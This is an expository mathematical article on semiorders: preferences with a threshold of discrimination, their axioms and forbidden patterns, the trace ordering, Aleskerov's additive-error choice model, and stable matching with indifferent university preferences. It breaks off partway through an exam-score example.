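# Semiorders and the Simplest Semiorders: Preferences with a Threshold of Discrimination

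## Rational preference and the trouble with transitive indifference

A semiorder models the preferences of a person who cannot tell very similar options apart. The person prefers one option to another only when its utility, a number representing how good they consider it, is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise, they are indifferent or prefer the other option. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced the name in 1956. In 2002 the decision theorist Fuad Aleskerov singled out two restricted classes, the simple and the simplest semiorders.

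The standard model of rational preference requires indifference to be transitive, so a person who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must also be indifferent between x and z. Semiorders drop this requirement and allow the person to prefer x to z.

### Preference as a relation

A binary relation on a set of options is a set of ordered pairs of those options. "Preferred to" is one such relation. It contains (x, y) when the person prefers x to y, and (y, x) when the person prefers y to x.

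Bouyssou and Vincke (2007), in *Binary relations and preference modelling*, define their basic terms using one yes-or-no question, asked about every ordered pair of options: is x at least as good as y? We write x R y when the answer is yes. Asking the question in both directions has four possible outcomes. If both answers are yes, the person is indifferent, written x I y. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, the person strictly prefers x, written x P y; the opposite answers give y P x. If both answers are no, the person cannot compare the options, perhaps because they lack information about one of them.

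Semiorders require R to be complete, so for any two options x and y, x R y or y R x holds, or both. P alone then determines I, because x I y holds exactly when the person prefers neither option to the other. A person can be indifferent in this sense because they have weighed the two options and find them equally good, or because they have failed to notice any difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) lists four properties that writers usually treat as part of the meaning of "strict preference" and "indifference". Strict preference is asymmetric (if x P y, then not y P x). Indifference is symmetric, holds between every option and itself, and excludes strict preference. The list does not include transitivity. A relation T is transitive if x T y and y T z together imply x T z, and one can assert or deny this separately for P, I and R.

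### Weak orders and utility

A weak order is a strict preference for which both P and I are transitive. There are two equivalent definitions. One requires R to be complete and transitive, and the other requires P to be asymmetric and negatively transitive. Negative transitivity means that if x is not preferred to y, and y is not preferred to z, then x is not preferred to z. Boman (2026) proves in *A Catalogue of Properties of Binary Relations* that asymmetry and negative transitivity together make P transitive. Suppose x P y and y P z, but not x P z. Since y P z, asymmetry rules out z P y. Because x is not preferred to z and z is not preferred to y, negative transitivity implies that x is not preferred to y, which contradicts x P y.

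On a finite set, a weak order is the same thing as a ranking by a utility function u, with x P y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Suppose a person is indifferent between a and b and prefers b to c. Since both indifference and strict preference are transitive, the person must also prefer a to c. If a I c, then b I a and a I c would give b I c, which is false. If c P a, then b P c and c P a would give b P a, which is also false.

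Now give each option a utility equal to the number of options that the person likes less. Apart from swapping the names of the options, there are only four weak orders on three options:

| Preferences | u(a) | u(b) | u(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a P b, b P c, a P c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a I b, both preferred to c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a preferred to both, b I c | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| all three indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

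The counting rule works for any finite number of options. If x P y, then by transitivity the person prefers x to y and to everything ranked below y, so u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least 1. If x I y, the step just taken with a, b and c shows that the same options rank below both, so u(x) = u(y). Conversely, any assignment of numbers produces a weak order, because "greater than" and "equal to" are both transitive among numbers. A person with a I b, b I c and a P c has no such utility function, since it would need u(a) = u(b) = u(c) and also u(a) > u(c).

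In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes reach the same result by grouping options that are indifferent to one another into classes and giving each class a number. Their proof also covers infinite sets whose classes can be listed one after another. The first class on the list gets 0, and each later class gets a number above all those used so far, below all of them, or between those of its two nearest neighbours, depending on its rank. Sets whose classes can't be listed this way need a further condition. The method depends on transitive indifference, because without it an option could belong to several classes.

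Only the order of these utilities is meaningful. The numbers 100, 1 and 0 represent the first row of the table just as well as 2, 1 and 0, so the relative sizes of the gaps have no meaning. This will matter once we introduce a threshold, because a threshold specifies how large a gap must be for one option to be preferred to another.

### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists have mostly assumed that preferences are weak orders. Jamison and Lau (1973) point out in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that this assumes people have virtually perfect powers of discrimination. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, illustrated the problem with an example about coffee, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. In the example, a person prefers a cup with one cube of sugar to a cup with five. There are 401 cups, numbered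 from 0 to 400, and cup i contains (1 + i/100)x grams of sugar, where x is the weight of one cube. Cup 0 therefore holds one cube, cup 400 holds five, and each cup holds a hundredth of a cube more than the last. Luce thought it evident that the person would be indifferent between any cup and the next.

Later writers usually count single grains. Bouyssou and Vincke use 101 cups with 0 to 100 grains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has 1,000 cups. The argument does not change. With c0 for cup 0, c1 for cup 1 and so on, it runs as follows:

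1. The person cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, so c0 I c1, c1 I c2, and so on up to c399 I c400.
2. Suppose indifference is transitive. Then c0 I c1 and c1 I c2 give c0 I c2.
3. That result and c2 I c3 give c0 I c3. After 399 such steps, c0 I c400.
4. But c0 P c400, because we picked a person who prefers one cube to five. Nobody can both prefer c0 to c400 and be indifferent between them.

One of these assumptions must be given up. The preference between the end cups stays, because the taster was chosen for having it. Giving up the first step would mean that the person has a definite preference between some two neighbouring cups, which differ by a hundredth of a cube. A weak order requires such a preference, because if u(c0) is greater than u(c400), the utility must fall at some step along the way. That leaves the transitivity of indifference, which fails when the person compares cup 0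 with each cup in turn and first has a preference. If that happens at cup 60, and the person likes it less than cup 0, then c0 I c59 and c59 I c60, but c0 P c60.

The same problem arises with loudness as with sugar. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who judges tone a to be as loud as tone b, and b as loud as c, but then finds to his surprise that a is definitely louder than c.

A defender of weak orders can reply that they are an idealisation. *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* describes the standard model as setting the just-noticeable difference (the smallest difference in a stimulus that a person reliably detects) to zero. A weak order would probably do very well for someone choosing among cups 0, 200 and 400, which are two cubes apart. It causes trouble when options lie close together on a scale, as prices, doses and quantities often do.

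Another reply is that the intransitivity lies in what people report, not in what they perceive. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor. If 0 to 9 grains always give one reading and 10 to 19 grains the next, then "same reading" is a transitive relation, but the robot can tell 9 grains from 10, and this kind of sharp boundary is what makes the weak order hard to believe. So Halpern lets the readings vary. After three sweet cups the robot's sense of taste may have dulled, and 112 grains may produce a reading of 10. Cups one grain apart now give readings that differ by at most one, and it seems reasonable for the robot to report two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings are that close. If three cups give readings of 10, 11 and 12, the robot reports the first two as equally sweet, and the last two, but not the first and third. This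 is Luce's pattern, although "same reading" is still a transitive relation between tastings.

This explains well how the pattern can arise, but it does little to defend transitive indifference as an assumption about choice. Each reading applies to a single tasting. Someone choosing among cups has preferences about the cups themselves, and the robot's only basis for those preferences is its reports.

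### Doubts before Luce

The idea of a threshold is much older than the semiorder. Gustav Fechner, a founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli), used it in 1860 to explain why people fail to tell close quantities apart. The mathematician Henri Poincaré illustrated its logical consequence with weights. A weight of 10 grams feels the same as one of 11, and 11 the same as 12, but people can tell 10 from 12. Poincaré wrote this as A = B, B = C, A < C, found it an intolerable contradiction, and suggested that the mind had invented the mathematical continuum to escape from it. It is a contradiction only if the equals signs mean equality. If they mean that a person notices no difference, which is how Luce took the matter, they describe a relation that is not transitive.

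Norbert Wiener had a formal theory of such relations before 1920. According to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), the threshold model appears in his 1915 paper and again in a 1939 paper by the economist W. E. Armstrong. Fishburn and Monjardet, in *Norbert Wiener on the theory of measurement (1914, 1915, 1921)* (1992), also credit Wiener with the wider class of interval orders, in which the threshold may vary from option to option. His work on measurement went almost unnoticed at the time.

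In economics the doubts began with Georgescu-Roegen (1936), whose article *The Pure Theory of Consumers Behavior* has a section on the transitivity condition. In it he also pioneered a probabilistic definition of preference, a contribution that *Probabilising the consumer* describes as neglected. Aleskerov (2006), in *Парадигма максимизации полезности и ее обобщения* (a survey of utility maximisation and its generalisations), reports that both Georgescu-Roegen and Armstrong thought transitive indifference highly questionable. Armstrong's best-known example concerns a child offered a bicycle or a pony.

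Some critics wanted to return to cardinal utility, which can be measured much as weight can, because a measured scale makes it easy to see how small differences could go unnoticed. According to Aleskerov, Luce in 1956 and Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes in 1958 added a formal model that allows non-transitive indifference without assuming cardinal utility. Luce called his theory a "non-statistical" counterpart of Fechner's just-noticeable difference, which depends on how often a subject detects a difference over many trials. In a semiorder, the person either has a preference or does not.

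### Two senses of non-transitive preference

The word "intransitive" has caused some confusion. Boman calls a relation "non-transitive" if transitivity fails at least once, and "anti-transitive" if x T y and y T z always exclude x T z. Indifference among the cups is non-transitive, but it is not anti-transitive, since the person is also indifferent between cup 0 and cup 2.

In a semiorder, strict preference (P) is always transitive. If x beats y by more than the threshold, and y beats z by more than the threshold, then x beats z by more than twice the threshold. The semiorder axioms imply that P is transitive even without numbers. Indifference may not be transitive, and when it isn't, neither is "at least as good as" (R). In the row of cups, c60 is at least as good as c59 and c59 is at least as good as c0, because the person is indifferent both times, yet c60 is not at least as good as c0.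 When R is not transitive but P is, philosophers and economists call R quasi-transitive, and this is the only sense in which preferences in a semiorder can be non-transitive.

Cyclic preference differs from intransitive indifference because strict preference itself forms a cycle: x P y, y P z and z P x. The best-known argument against it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp after paying thirty cents. A semiorder cannot contain such a cycle, because each trade would have to raise utility by more than the threshold, yet the last would have to return it to its starting value.

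The two are easy to confuse because unnoticed differences can produce preference cycles when options have several attributes. In George Schumm's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she likes its red ball better and notices no other difference. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, which completes the cycle.

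Within each colour, her preferences form a semiorder. With a threshold of 1, the red balls of boxes 1, 2 and 3 could have utilities of 1.2, 0 and 0.6, the green balls 0.6, 1.2 and 0, and the blue balls 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Every box then totals 1.8, so she would be indifferent among all three if she applied her threshold to the totals. The cycle appears because she applies it to each colour first and leaves out the differences she has not noticed.

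## Semiorders: axioms, forbidden patterns and structure

An observer cannot see a person's utilities or threshold directly, only which option the person prefers in each pair, if either. The semiorder axioms are conditions on those preferences alone, so an observer can check them without knowing the utilities or the threshold.

### The three axioms

Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's original axioms to the version that many later writers use. A relation P is a semiorder if the following conditions hold for all options x, y, z and w:

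- Irreflexivity: x P x never holds.
- The Ferrers condition: if x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y.
- Semitransitivity: if x P y and y P z, then x P w or w P z.

The Ferrers condition, which Aleskerov calls strong intervality, requires that if x is preferred to y and z is preferred to w, then x is preferred to w, or z is preferred to y, or both. Semitransitivity requires that if x is preferred to y and y is preferred to z, then any other option w is worse than x or better than z.

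All three axioms follow from a utility function with a constant threshold. If the threshold is the unit of utility, x P y holds exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1. P is irreflexive because u(x) is never greater than u(x) + 1.

For the Ferrers condition, suppose x P y and z P w, so u(x) > u(y) + 1 and u(z) > u(w) + 1. If u(x) is at least as large as u(z), then u(x) > u(w) + 1, so x P w. If u(z) is larger than u(x), then u(z) > u(y) + 1, so z P y.

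For semitransitivity, suppose that x P y and y P z, and let w be any option. If u(w) ≤ u(y), then u(x) > u(y) + 1 ≥ u(w) + 1, so x P w. If u(w) > u(y), then u(w) > u(y) > u(z) + 1, so w P z.

Only semitransitivity needs the threshold to be constant. In *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006) prove the Ferrers condition for any rule on which x P y holds when u(x) exceeds a bar v(y), however the bar varies between options. If u(z) exceeds the bar for w, so does any utility at least as high. The proof of semitransitivity also assumes that if w has a lower utility than y, the bar for w is no higher than the bar for y. A constant threshold guarantees this, since each bar is then one unit above the option's own utility. In an interval order the threshold may vary, so semitransitivity can fail, but the Ferrers condition always holds.

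These derivations assume a utility function with a constant threshold and deduce the axioms. Scott and Suppes proved that, conversely, any relation on a finite set that satisfies the axioms has such a utility function.

The axioms imply that P is transitive. If x P y and y P z, the Ferrers condition gives x P z or y P y, and irreflexivity excludes y P y, so x P z. P is also asymmetric, because x P y and y P x would give x P x. Every semiorder is therefore a strict partial order, that is, an irreflexive and transitive relation.

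Some authors use "semiorder" for the relation "at least as good as" (R) instead of for P. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020), for example, calls R a semiorder and P a strict semiorder. The difference is only in naming, because x R y holds exactly when y P x does not, so each relation determines the other. Aleskerov and colleagues show that R satisfies the Ferrers condition and semitransitivity exactly when P does.

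### Five cups of coffee

Suppose a person with a threshold of 1 gives five cups of coffee, c1 to c5, the utilities 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.5. Higher-numbered cups are better here, unlike in Luce's row of 401. Neighbouring cups differ by only 0.6 or 0.7, too little for a preference, while cups two or more places apart differ by at least 1.2, which is enough. So the person prefers each cup to exactly those two or more places below it.

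In the table, P means the person prefers the cup on the left to the cup at the top, I means they are indifferent, and a dot means they prefer the cup at the top.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5 | P | P | P | I | I |
| c4 | P | P | I | I | I |
| c3 | P | I | I | I | · |
| c2 | I | I | I | · | · |
| c1 | I | I | · | · | · |

The preferences c5 P c3 and c3 P c1 illustrate semitransitivity. The other two cups, c2 and c4, both satisfy the condition because c5 P c2 and c4 P c1.

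The entries marked P form a staircase in the upper left corner, with three in the first row, two in the second and one in the third. This shape comes from the Ferrers condition. Suppose the row for x had a P under y where the row for z had none, and the row for z had a P under w where the row for x had none. Then x P y and z P w would hold without x P w or z P y, which the condition forbids. So of any two rows, one has a P everywhere that the other does, and we can sort the rows by how many Ps they contain. The same argument applies to columns. The condition is named after Ferrers diagrams, which have this outline.

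An interval order also has a staircase, but its rows and columns may need different orders of the options. In a semiorder, semitransitivity ensures that one order works for both. Here the rows list that order from c5 down to c1 and the columns from c1 up to c5.

### Luce's original axioms

Luce stated his axioms for two relations at once, strict preference and indifference:

1. For any options x and y, exactly one of x P y, y P x and x I y holds.
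2. x I x holds for every option x.
3. If x P y, y I z and z P w, then x P w.
4. If x P y, y P z and y I w, then x I w and z I w do not both hold.

Janowitz (1994) notes in *Tolerances, interval orders, and semiorders* that these axioms define the same relations as the version in P alone. To derive Luce's version from the one in P alone, let x I y mean, as before, that there is no preference either way. Since P is asymmetric, exactly one of x P y, y P x and x I y holds for any pair, and irreflexivity gives x I x. If x P y, y I z and z P w, the Ferrers condition gives x P w or z P y. Since y I z excludes z P y, we have x P w. If x P y and y P z, semitransitivity gives x P w or w P z, so w cannot be indifferent to both x and z.

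In the other direction, Luce's first two axioms imply irreflexivity, because x I x holds and excludes x P x. His third axiom makes P transitive, because x P y, y I y and y P w together imply x P w.

To prove the Ferrers condition, suppose that x P y and z P w, but not z P y. Then either y I z or y P z. If y I z, then x P w by the third axiom. If y P z, then x P w by transitivity.

To prove semitransitivity, suppose that x P y and y P z, but that neither x P w nor w P z holds. Transitivity rules out y P w, which would give x P w, and w P y, which would give w P z, so y I w. It also rules out w P x, which would give w P y, and z P w, which would give y P w. So w is indifferent to x, y and z, which contradicts Luce's fourth axiom.

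*Simple Laws about Nonprominent Properties of Binary Relations* (Burghardt, 2018) uses a definition between these two. It requires P to be asymmetric, keeps Luce's third axiom, and replaces the fourth with the condition that when x P y and y P z, no option is indifferent to all of x, y and z.

### Forbidden patterns

One can also describe semiorders by the small patterns of options they never contain. Each pattern consists of two chains. A chain is a list of options in which the person prefers each option to all those after it. The person is indifferent between any option in one chain and any option in the other. A pattern's name gives the lengths of its chains.

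| Pattern | Strict preferences | Indifferences | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2+1 | x P y | z with x and y | negative transitivity |
| 2+2 | x P y, z P w | x and y with z and w | Ferrers condition |
| 3+1 | x P y, y P z, x P z | w with x, y and z | semitransitivity |

A strict partial order is a semiorder exactly when it contains neither 2+2 nor 3+1. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states this as a theorem, while *Limits of interval orders and semiorders* (2011) and *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (2017) use it as the definition.

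A threshold excludes both patterns. In 2+2, the better options are x and z. The one with the higher utility exceeds both y and w by more than the threshold, so the person cannot be indifferent between the options in every pair across the two chains. In 3+1, x exceeds z by more than twice the threshold. But indifference requires w to lie within one threshold of both, which is possible only if they are at most two thresholds apart.

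The theorem does not depend on utilities, and its proof shows that each pattern is the only way to break one of the axioms. A semiorder cannot contain 2+2, because x P y and z P w hold there without x P w or z P y. Conversely, suppose that a strict partial order breaks the Ferrers condition, so that x P y and z P w hold but x P w and z P y do not. Transitivity then rules out every other preference between {x, y} and {z, w}:

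- x P z would give x P w, and z P x would give z P y.
- y P w would give x P w, and w P y would give z P y.
- w P x would give z P x and then z P y.
- y P z would give x P z and then x P w.

The person is therefore indifferent between the options of one pair and those of the other. The four options are also distinct. If x and z were the same option, for example, z P w would mean x P w, which contradicts this indifference. The other cases are just as short. So the four options form 2+2.

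Now suppose that a strict partial order breaks semitransitivity, so that x P y and y P z hold but x P w and w P z do not. If w were better than x or y, transitivity would make it better than z. If it were worse than y or z, transitivity would make it worse than x. The assumptions rule out both, so w is indifferent to all three. It is distinct from y and z because x is better than both of them but not better than w, and distinct from x because x is better than z and w is not. The four options therefore form 3+1.

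Both patterns can occur in preferences that seem reasonable. For example, someone may prefer a large coffee to a small coffee and a large tea to a small tea, but have no preference between any coffee and any tea. These preferences form the pattern 2+2, which no single utility scale with a threshold can represent, even if the threshold varies.

The pattern 3+1 appears if we add a sixth cup, w, with no label, so the person is unsure how much sugar it contains. This cup has a utility of 0.8 and its own threshold of 2, so the person prefers another cup to w only if that cup's utility is more than 2 higher. Even c5 is only 1.7 higher than w, and w is only 0.8 higher than c1, less than the usual threshold of 1, so the person is indifferent between w and every other cup. Since c5 P c3 and c3 P c1, these three cups and w form 3+1. The six cups therefore don't form a semiorder, but they do form an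 interval order, which excludes only 2+2.

The two axioms are independent. The pattern 2+2 satisfies semitransitivity because it has no two preferences in a row, and 3+1 satisfies the Ferrers condition.

### The pattern that separates semiorders from weak orders

A strict partial order is a weak order exactly when it excludes 2+1. Weak orders are the strict partial orders that are negatively transitive, meaning that if x P y, then every option z satisfies x P z or z P y. The pattern 2+1 violates this condition because it contains a z that is indifferent to both x and y. Conversely, suppose that x P y holds but some z satisfies neither x P z nor z P y. By transitivity, z P x would give z P y, and y P z would give x P z, so z must be indifferent to both x and y. The three options then form 2+1.

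Removing one option from 2+2, or one of the three chained options from 3+1, leaves 2+1. A weak order contains no 2+1, so it also contains no 2+2 or 3+1 and is therefore a semiorder. In *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, Van Rooij (2009) ranks the types from strongest to weakest as weak orders, semiorders, interval orders and strict partial orders, with each type a special case of the next.

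With only three options, 2+1 is the only semiorder that is not a weak order. The patterns 2+2 and 3+1 need four options, so on three options every strict partial order is a semiorder. We can go through them by the number of strict preferences they contain:

- With none, the person is indifferent among all three options, which is a weak order.
- With one, x P y, the third option is indifferent to both. This is 2+1.
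- With two, the preferences must share an option. They cannot be x P y and y P z, because transitivity would add x P z as a third. So either one option is better than both the others or both the others are better than it, and in each case the remaining two are indifferent. These are weak orders.
- With three, every pair has a preference. Transitivity and irreflexivity exclude a cycle, so the options form a chain, which is a weak order.

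Every semiorder that is not a weak order contains 2+1, however large it is. Among the five cups the pattern occurs three times: c3 P c1 with c2 indifferent to both, c4 P c2 with c3 indifferent to both, and c5 P c3 with c4 indifferent to both.

### The trace: a weak order inside every semiorder

Although indifference in a semiorder need not be transitive, the preferences still determine a complete ranking of the options. Say that x beats y when x P y. Then x ranks at least as high as y, written x T y, if two things are true:

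- x beats every option that y beats;
- every option that beats x also beats y.

Aleskerov and colleagues call T the trace of P. Scott and Suppes had already used it in their 1958 proof. For the five cups, the comparisons are as follows:

| Cup | Beats | Loses to | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| c5 | c1, c2, c3 | none | 3 |
| c4 | c1, c2 | none | 2 |
| c3 | c1 | c5 | 0 |
| c2 | none | c4, c5 | −2 |
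| c1 | none | c3, c4, c5 | −3 |

The trace ranks the cups c5, c4, c3, c2, c1, the same order as their utilities. It ranks c5 above c4, even though the person has no preference between them, because c5 beats c3 and c4 does not. Both parts of the definition are necessary. Wins alone would leave c1 and c2 tied, since neither beats anything, and losses alone would leave c4 and c5 tied.

In any finite semiorder, sorting the options by wins minus losses gives the trace. A higher-ranked option beats every option that a lower-ranked one beats, loses only to options that also beat the lower-ranked one, and has at least one more win or one fewer loss.

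The trace is always transitive. If x beats everything that y beats, and y beats everything that z beats, then x beats everything that z beats, and the same goes for losses. To see that it is complete, suppose that x and y were not comparable, so each has an advantage that the other lacks. There are three possibilities:

1. Each beats something that the other does not. Then x P w and y P z hold without x P z or y P w, which breaks the Ferrers condition.
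2. Each loses to something that the other does not. Then z P x and w P y hold without z P y or w P x, which also breaks the Ferrers condition.
3. One of them, say y, beats some z that x does not beat, but also loses to some w that x does not lose to. Then w P y and y P z hold without w P x or x P z, which breaks semitransitivity.

None of these three situations can happen in a semiorder, so its trace is a weak order, meaning a complete and transitive ranking. Conversely, any failure of the Ferrers condition or semitransitivity produces one of them, so Aleskerov and colleagues conclude that the trace is complete exactly when P satisfies both conditions.

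The unlabelled cup w shows what goes wrong in an interval order. Since w neither beats nor loses to anything, it ranks below c4 and c5 and above c1 and c2. But it is not comparable with c3, because c3 beats c1 but also loses to c5, and w does neither.

If x P y, then x ranks strictly above y in the trace. By transitivity, x has every win that y has and y has every loss that x has, and x also has a win over y. Scott and Suppes point out the stronger fact that a preference still holds if we replace the better option with one that ranks at least as high, or the worse option with one that ranks no higher. Since c4 P c2, for example, c5 P c1 must also hold. This is why the table has a staircase shape when its rows and columns are ordered by the trace.

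If the person is indifferent between two options, they are also indifferent between either of them and anything ranked in between, because a preference across the shorter distance would imply one across the longer distance. Janowitz states this property using only indifference and a line of options. If a I b and c I d, then the higher of a and c is indifferent to the higher of b and d, and the lower of a and c to the lower of b and d. The indifference relation of every semiorder has this property when the options are put in a suitable line, such as the order of the trace with ties broken arbitrarily. Conversely, if any symmetric relation on a line of options has this property and relates each option to itself, then treating it as indifference and preferring the higher option in every other pair gives a semiorder.

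When P is a weak order, the trace is the original ranking, because indifferent options have the same wins and losses. In other semiorders, the trace ranks some indifferent options above others, but it may not recover every difference in utility. Suppose we add a sixth cup, with a utility of 0.65, to the five labelled cups. The person is indifferent between it and each of c1, c2 and c3, and prefers c4 and c5 to it. c2 has the same wins and losses, so the two cups tie in the trace even though c2 has a utility of 0.6. A seventh cup with a utility of 1.62 would break the tie, because it exceeds c2 by 1.02 but the sixth cup by only 0.97.

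## Simple and simplest semiorders

Aleskerov (2002), in *Simple and Simplest Semiorders in Extremizational Choice with Additive Error*, studied the two classes in a model of choice where each option has its own margin of error and the threshold for a pair of options is the sum of their two errors.

This section does not give the exact conditions that define the two classes. The abstracts and journal records of Aleskerov's articles name the classes without defining them, and his 2006 survey cites the articles without repeating the definitions. The conditions derived below may therefore differ from his.

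### Choice with an additive error

Let u(x) be a person's estimate of the utility of option x, and let δ(x) be the largest error that the estimate could contain. The rule is that x P y holds exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ(x) + δ(y).

Rearranging the inequality gives u(x) − δ(x) > u(y) + δ(y). The left side is the lowest utility x could have, and the right side is the highest y could have. So the person prefers x to y only if x would still be better with both errors at their worst. The person may choose any option that no other option in the set beats. "Extremizational" in Aleskerov's title refers to this kind of choice, in which the person looks for the highest utility.

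Aleskerov illustrates thresholds that depend on both options with three paintings in a gallery: a Vrubel at $21,400, a Korovin at $19,800 and a Malevich at $19,300. The buyer thinks more expensive paintings are better, but ignores price differences of up to $2,000 between the Vrubel and the Korovin, $2,500 between the Vrubel and the Malevich, and $200 between the Korovin and the Malevich. The actual differences are $1,600, $2,100 and $500. The buyer therefore prefers the Korovin to the Malevich and is indifferent between the Vrubel and either of them, which is the pattern 2+1.

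These three thresholds are almost additive. To write them as sums, we would need errors of $2,150 for the Vrubel, $350 for the Malevich and −$150 for the Korovin. The negative number causes trouble, because the rule would then make the buyer prefer the Korovin to itself: the difference in utility is 0, which is greater than −$300. Slightly different errors give the same preferences without this problem:

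| Painting | Price | Error | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrubel | $21,400 | $2,000 | $19,400 | $23,400 |
| Korovin | $19,800 | $100 | $19,700 | $19,900 |
| Malevich | $19,300 | $200 | $19,100 | $19,500 |

The Korovin's lowest value is above the Malevich's highest, and the Vrubel's range overlaps both. The buyer may choose the Vrubel or the Korovin when offered all three, and may choose either painting when offered only the Vrubel and the Malevich.

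Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2007), in *Utility Maximization Within a Threshold Depending on Both Compared Alternatives*, prove that an additive threshold always produces a biorder, a relation that satisfies the Ferrers condition but need not be irreflexive. If the threshold is never negative, no option can beat itself, so the relation is an interval order. The title of another of Aleskerov's 2002 articles includes this requirement, as an "additive non-negative error function". A negative threshold can still describe mistakes, as in Aleskerov's example of someone who holds two objects and judges the lighter one to be heavier.

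With non-negative errors, the additive rule produces the same relations as a threshold that depends on only one option. Suppose x P y holds when u(x) > u(y) + t(y). If we add half of each option's threshold to its utility and treat the other half as its error, the lowest value of x is u(x) and the highest value of y is u(y) + t(y), so the preferences are unchanged. The unlabelled cup w, which had a utility of 0.8 and a threshold of 2, now has a utility of 1.8 and an error of 1. The five labelled cups each gain 0.5 in utility and have an error of 0.5.

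### When the errors produce a semiorder

If every option has the same error, the threshold is constant at twice that error and the relation is a semiorder. Unequal errors also produce a semiorder as long as, for every pair of options, the errors differ by no more than the utilities do:

|δ(x) − δ(y)| ≤ |u(x) − u(y)|.

Under this condition, no option's range extends beyond another's at both ends. If w has a lower utility than y, neither end of w's range is higher than the corresponding end of y's. The earlier proof of semitransitivity uses only this fact.

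The unlabelled cup fails the condition because its utility, now 1.8, differs from c3's utility of 1.7 by 0.1, while their errors differ by 0.5. Its range therefore extends beyond that of c3 at both ends, which lets it overlap c5, c3 and c1 and form the pattern 3+1 with them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The errors of the Vrubel and the Korovin differ by $1,900 and their prices by only $1,600, yet the buyer's preferences are a semiorder, as any strict partial order on three options is. No constant threshold can represent these preferences if we keep the prices as utilities, since it would have to be at least $2,100 for the buyer to be indifferent between the Vrubel and the Malevich, but below $500 for the buyer to prefer the Korovin to the Malevich. A constant threshold of 1 does represent them if we give the Korovin a utility of 1.2, the Vrubel 0.6 and the Malevich 0. Preferences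 that arise from very unequal errors on one scale can therefore have a constant threshold on another.

### The two restricted classes

Agaev (2002) published a two-page note, *A Characteristic Condition for Simple Partial Ordering Relations*, in the same journal issue as Aleskerov's article. The note gives a condition that characterises the simple class, which Aleskerov defined and Agaev calls "simple partial orderings". Every relation in the class satisfies this condition and no other relation does, so it can replace the definition as a test. The one-sentence abstract does not include the condition.

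Fishburn (1997) uses the word "simplest" differently in *Generalizations of Semiorders*, suggesting that semiorders may be the simplest class of partial orders that allow for thresholds of discrimination. He compares all semiorders with more general relations, while Aleskerov's simplest semiorders are only some of the semiorders.

Even without the definitions, we can narrow down where 2+1 falls. It is the smallest semiorder that is not a weak order, and every larger semiorder that is not a weak order contains it. Conditions that apply to all options alike, such as the Ferrers condition and semitransitivity, still hold when we remove some of the options. So if conditions of this kind define a class of semiorders, the class either includes 2+1 or consists entirely of weak orders. This does not tell us whether the class includes the five cups, because their three copies of 2+1 overlap, and a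 condition could hold for a single copy but fail for the cups.

### Matching applicants to universities

Simplest semiorders are used in matching theory, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley founded in 1962 with a study of college admissions and marriage. In their model, applicants and universities rank each other strictly, and each university has a fixed number of places. Kisel'gof (2011), in *Matchings with Simplest Semiorder Preference Relations*, replaces the universities' rankings with simplest semiorders, so a university can be indifferent between applicants. Kisel'gof (2014), in *Generalized matchings for preferences represented by simplest semiorder*, describes the model more fully, with applicants still ranking universities strictly.

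A matching assigns each applicant to at most one university without exceeding any university's number of places. An applicant and a university block a matching if the applicant prefers that university to their own assignment, and the university either has a free place or prefers the applicant to someone it has admitted. A matching is stable if no pair blocks it and nobody has an assignment they would refuse. Blocking has to require strict preference, because otherwise, if two applicants wanted the only place at a university that was indifferent between them, whichever missed out would block the matching, and no stable matching would exist.

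Kisel'gof proves that a stable matching always exists in this model. One way to see this uses linear extensions. A linear extension of a university's preferences is a strict ranking of all the applicants that keeps every preference the university has and breaks every tie. Choose a linear extension for each university and apply Gale and Shapley's procedure, called deferred acceptance:

1. Each applicant applies to their first choice.
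2. Each university provisionally keeps the highest-ranked applicants it has places for, and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to their next choice, and the universities compare the new applicants with those they have kept.
4. The procedure ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

Gale and Shapley showed that the resulting matching is stable for the strict rankings. It is also stable for the original preferences. If a university prefers one applicant to another, the linear extension ranks them in the same order, so any pair that blocked the matching under the original preferences would also block it under the rankings.

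Kisel'gof also proved the converse, that every stable matching is compatible with some linear extension of the preferences. For each university, consider the applicants it admitted and those who would rather be there than where they are. Because the matching is stable, the university does not prefer anyone in the second group to anyone in the first. We can therefore add a ranking of the first group above the second without creating a cycle. A cycle would require a chain of preferences from someone in the second group to someone in the first, and by transitivity the university would then prefer the former to the latter, contradicting stability. The enlarged relation therefore has a linear extension, as does any relation without cycles on a finite set.

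Both arguments use only the fact that the universities' preferences are strict partial orders. The results therefore hold for all semiorders and interval orders, and we learn little from them about what distinguishes the simplest semiorders.

### An example with exam scores

Suppose three universities, North, Centre and South, have one place each and set their own exams. Each prefers one applicant to another only if the first scored more than 5 points higher.

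| Applicant | Order of choice | North exam | Centre exam | South exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Centre, North, South | 90 | 76 | 78 |
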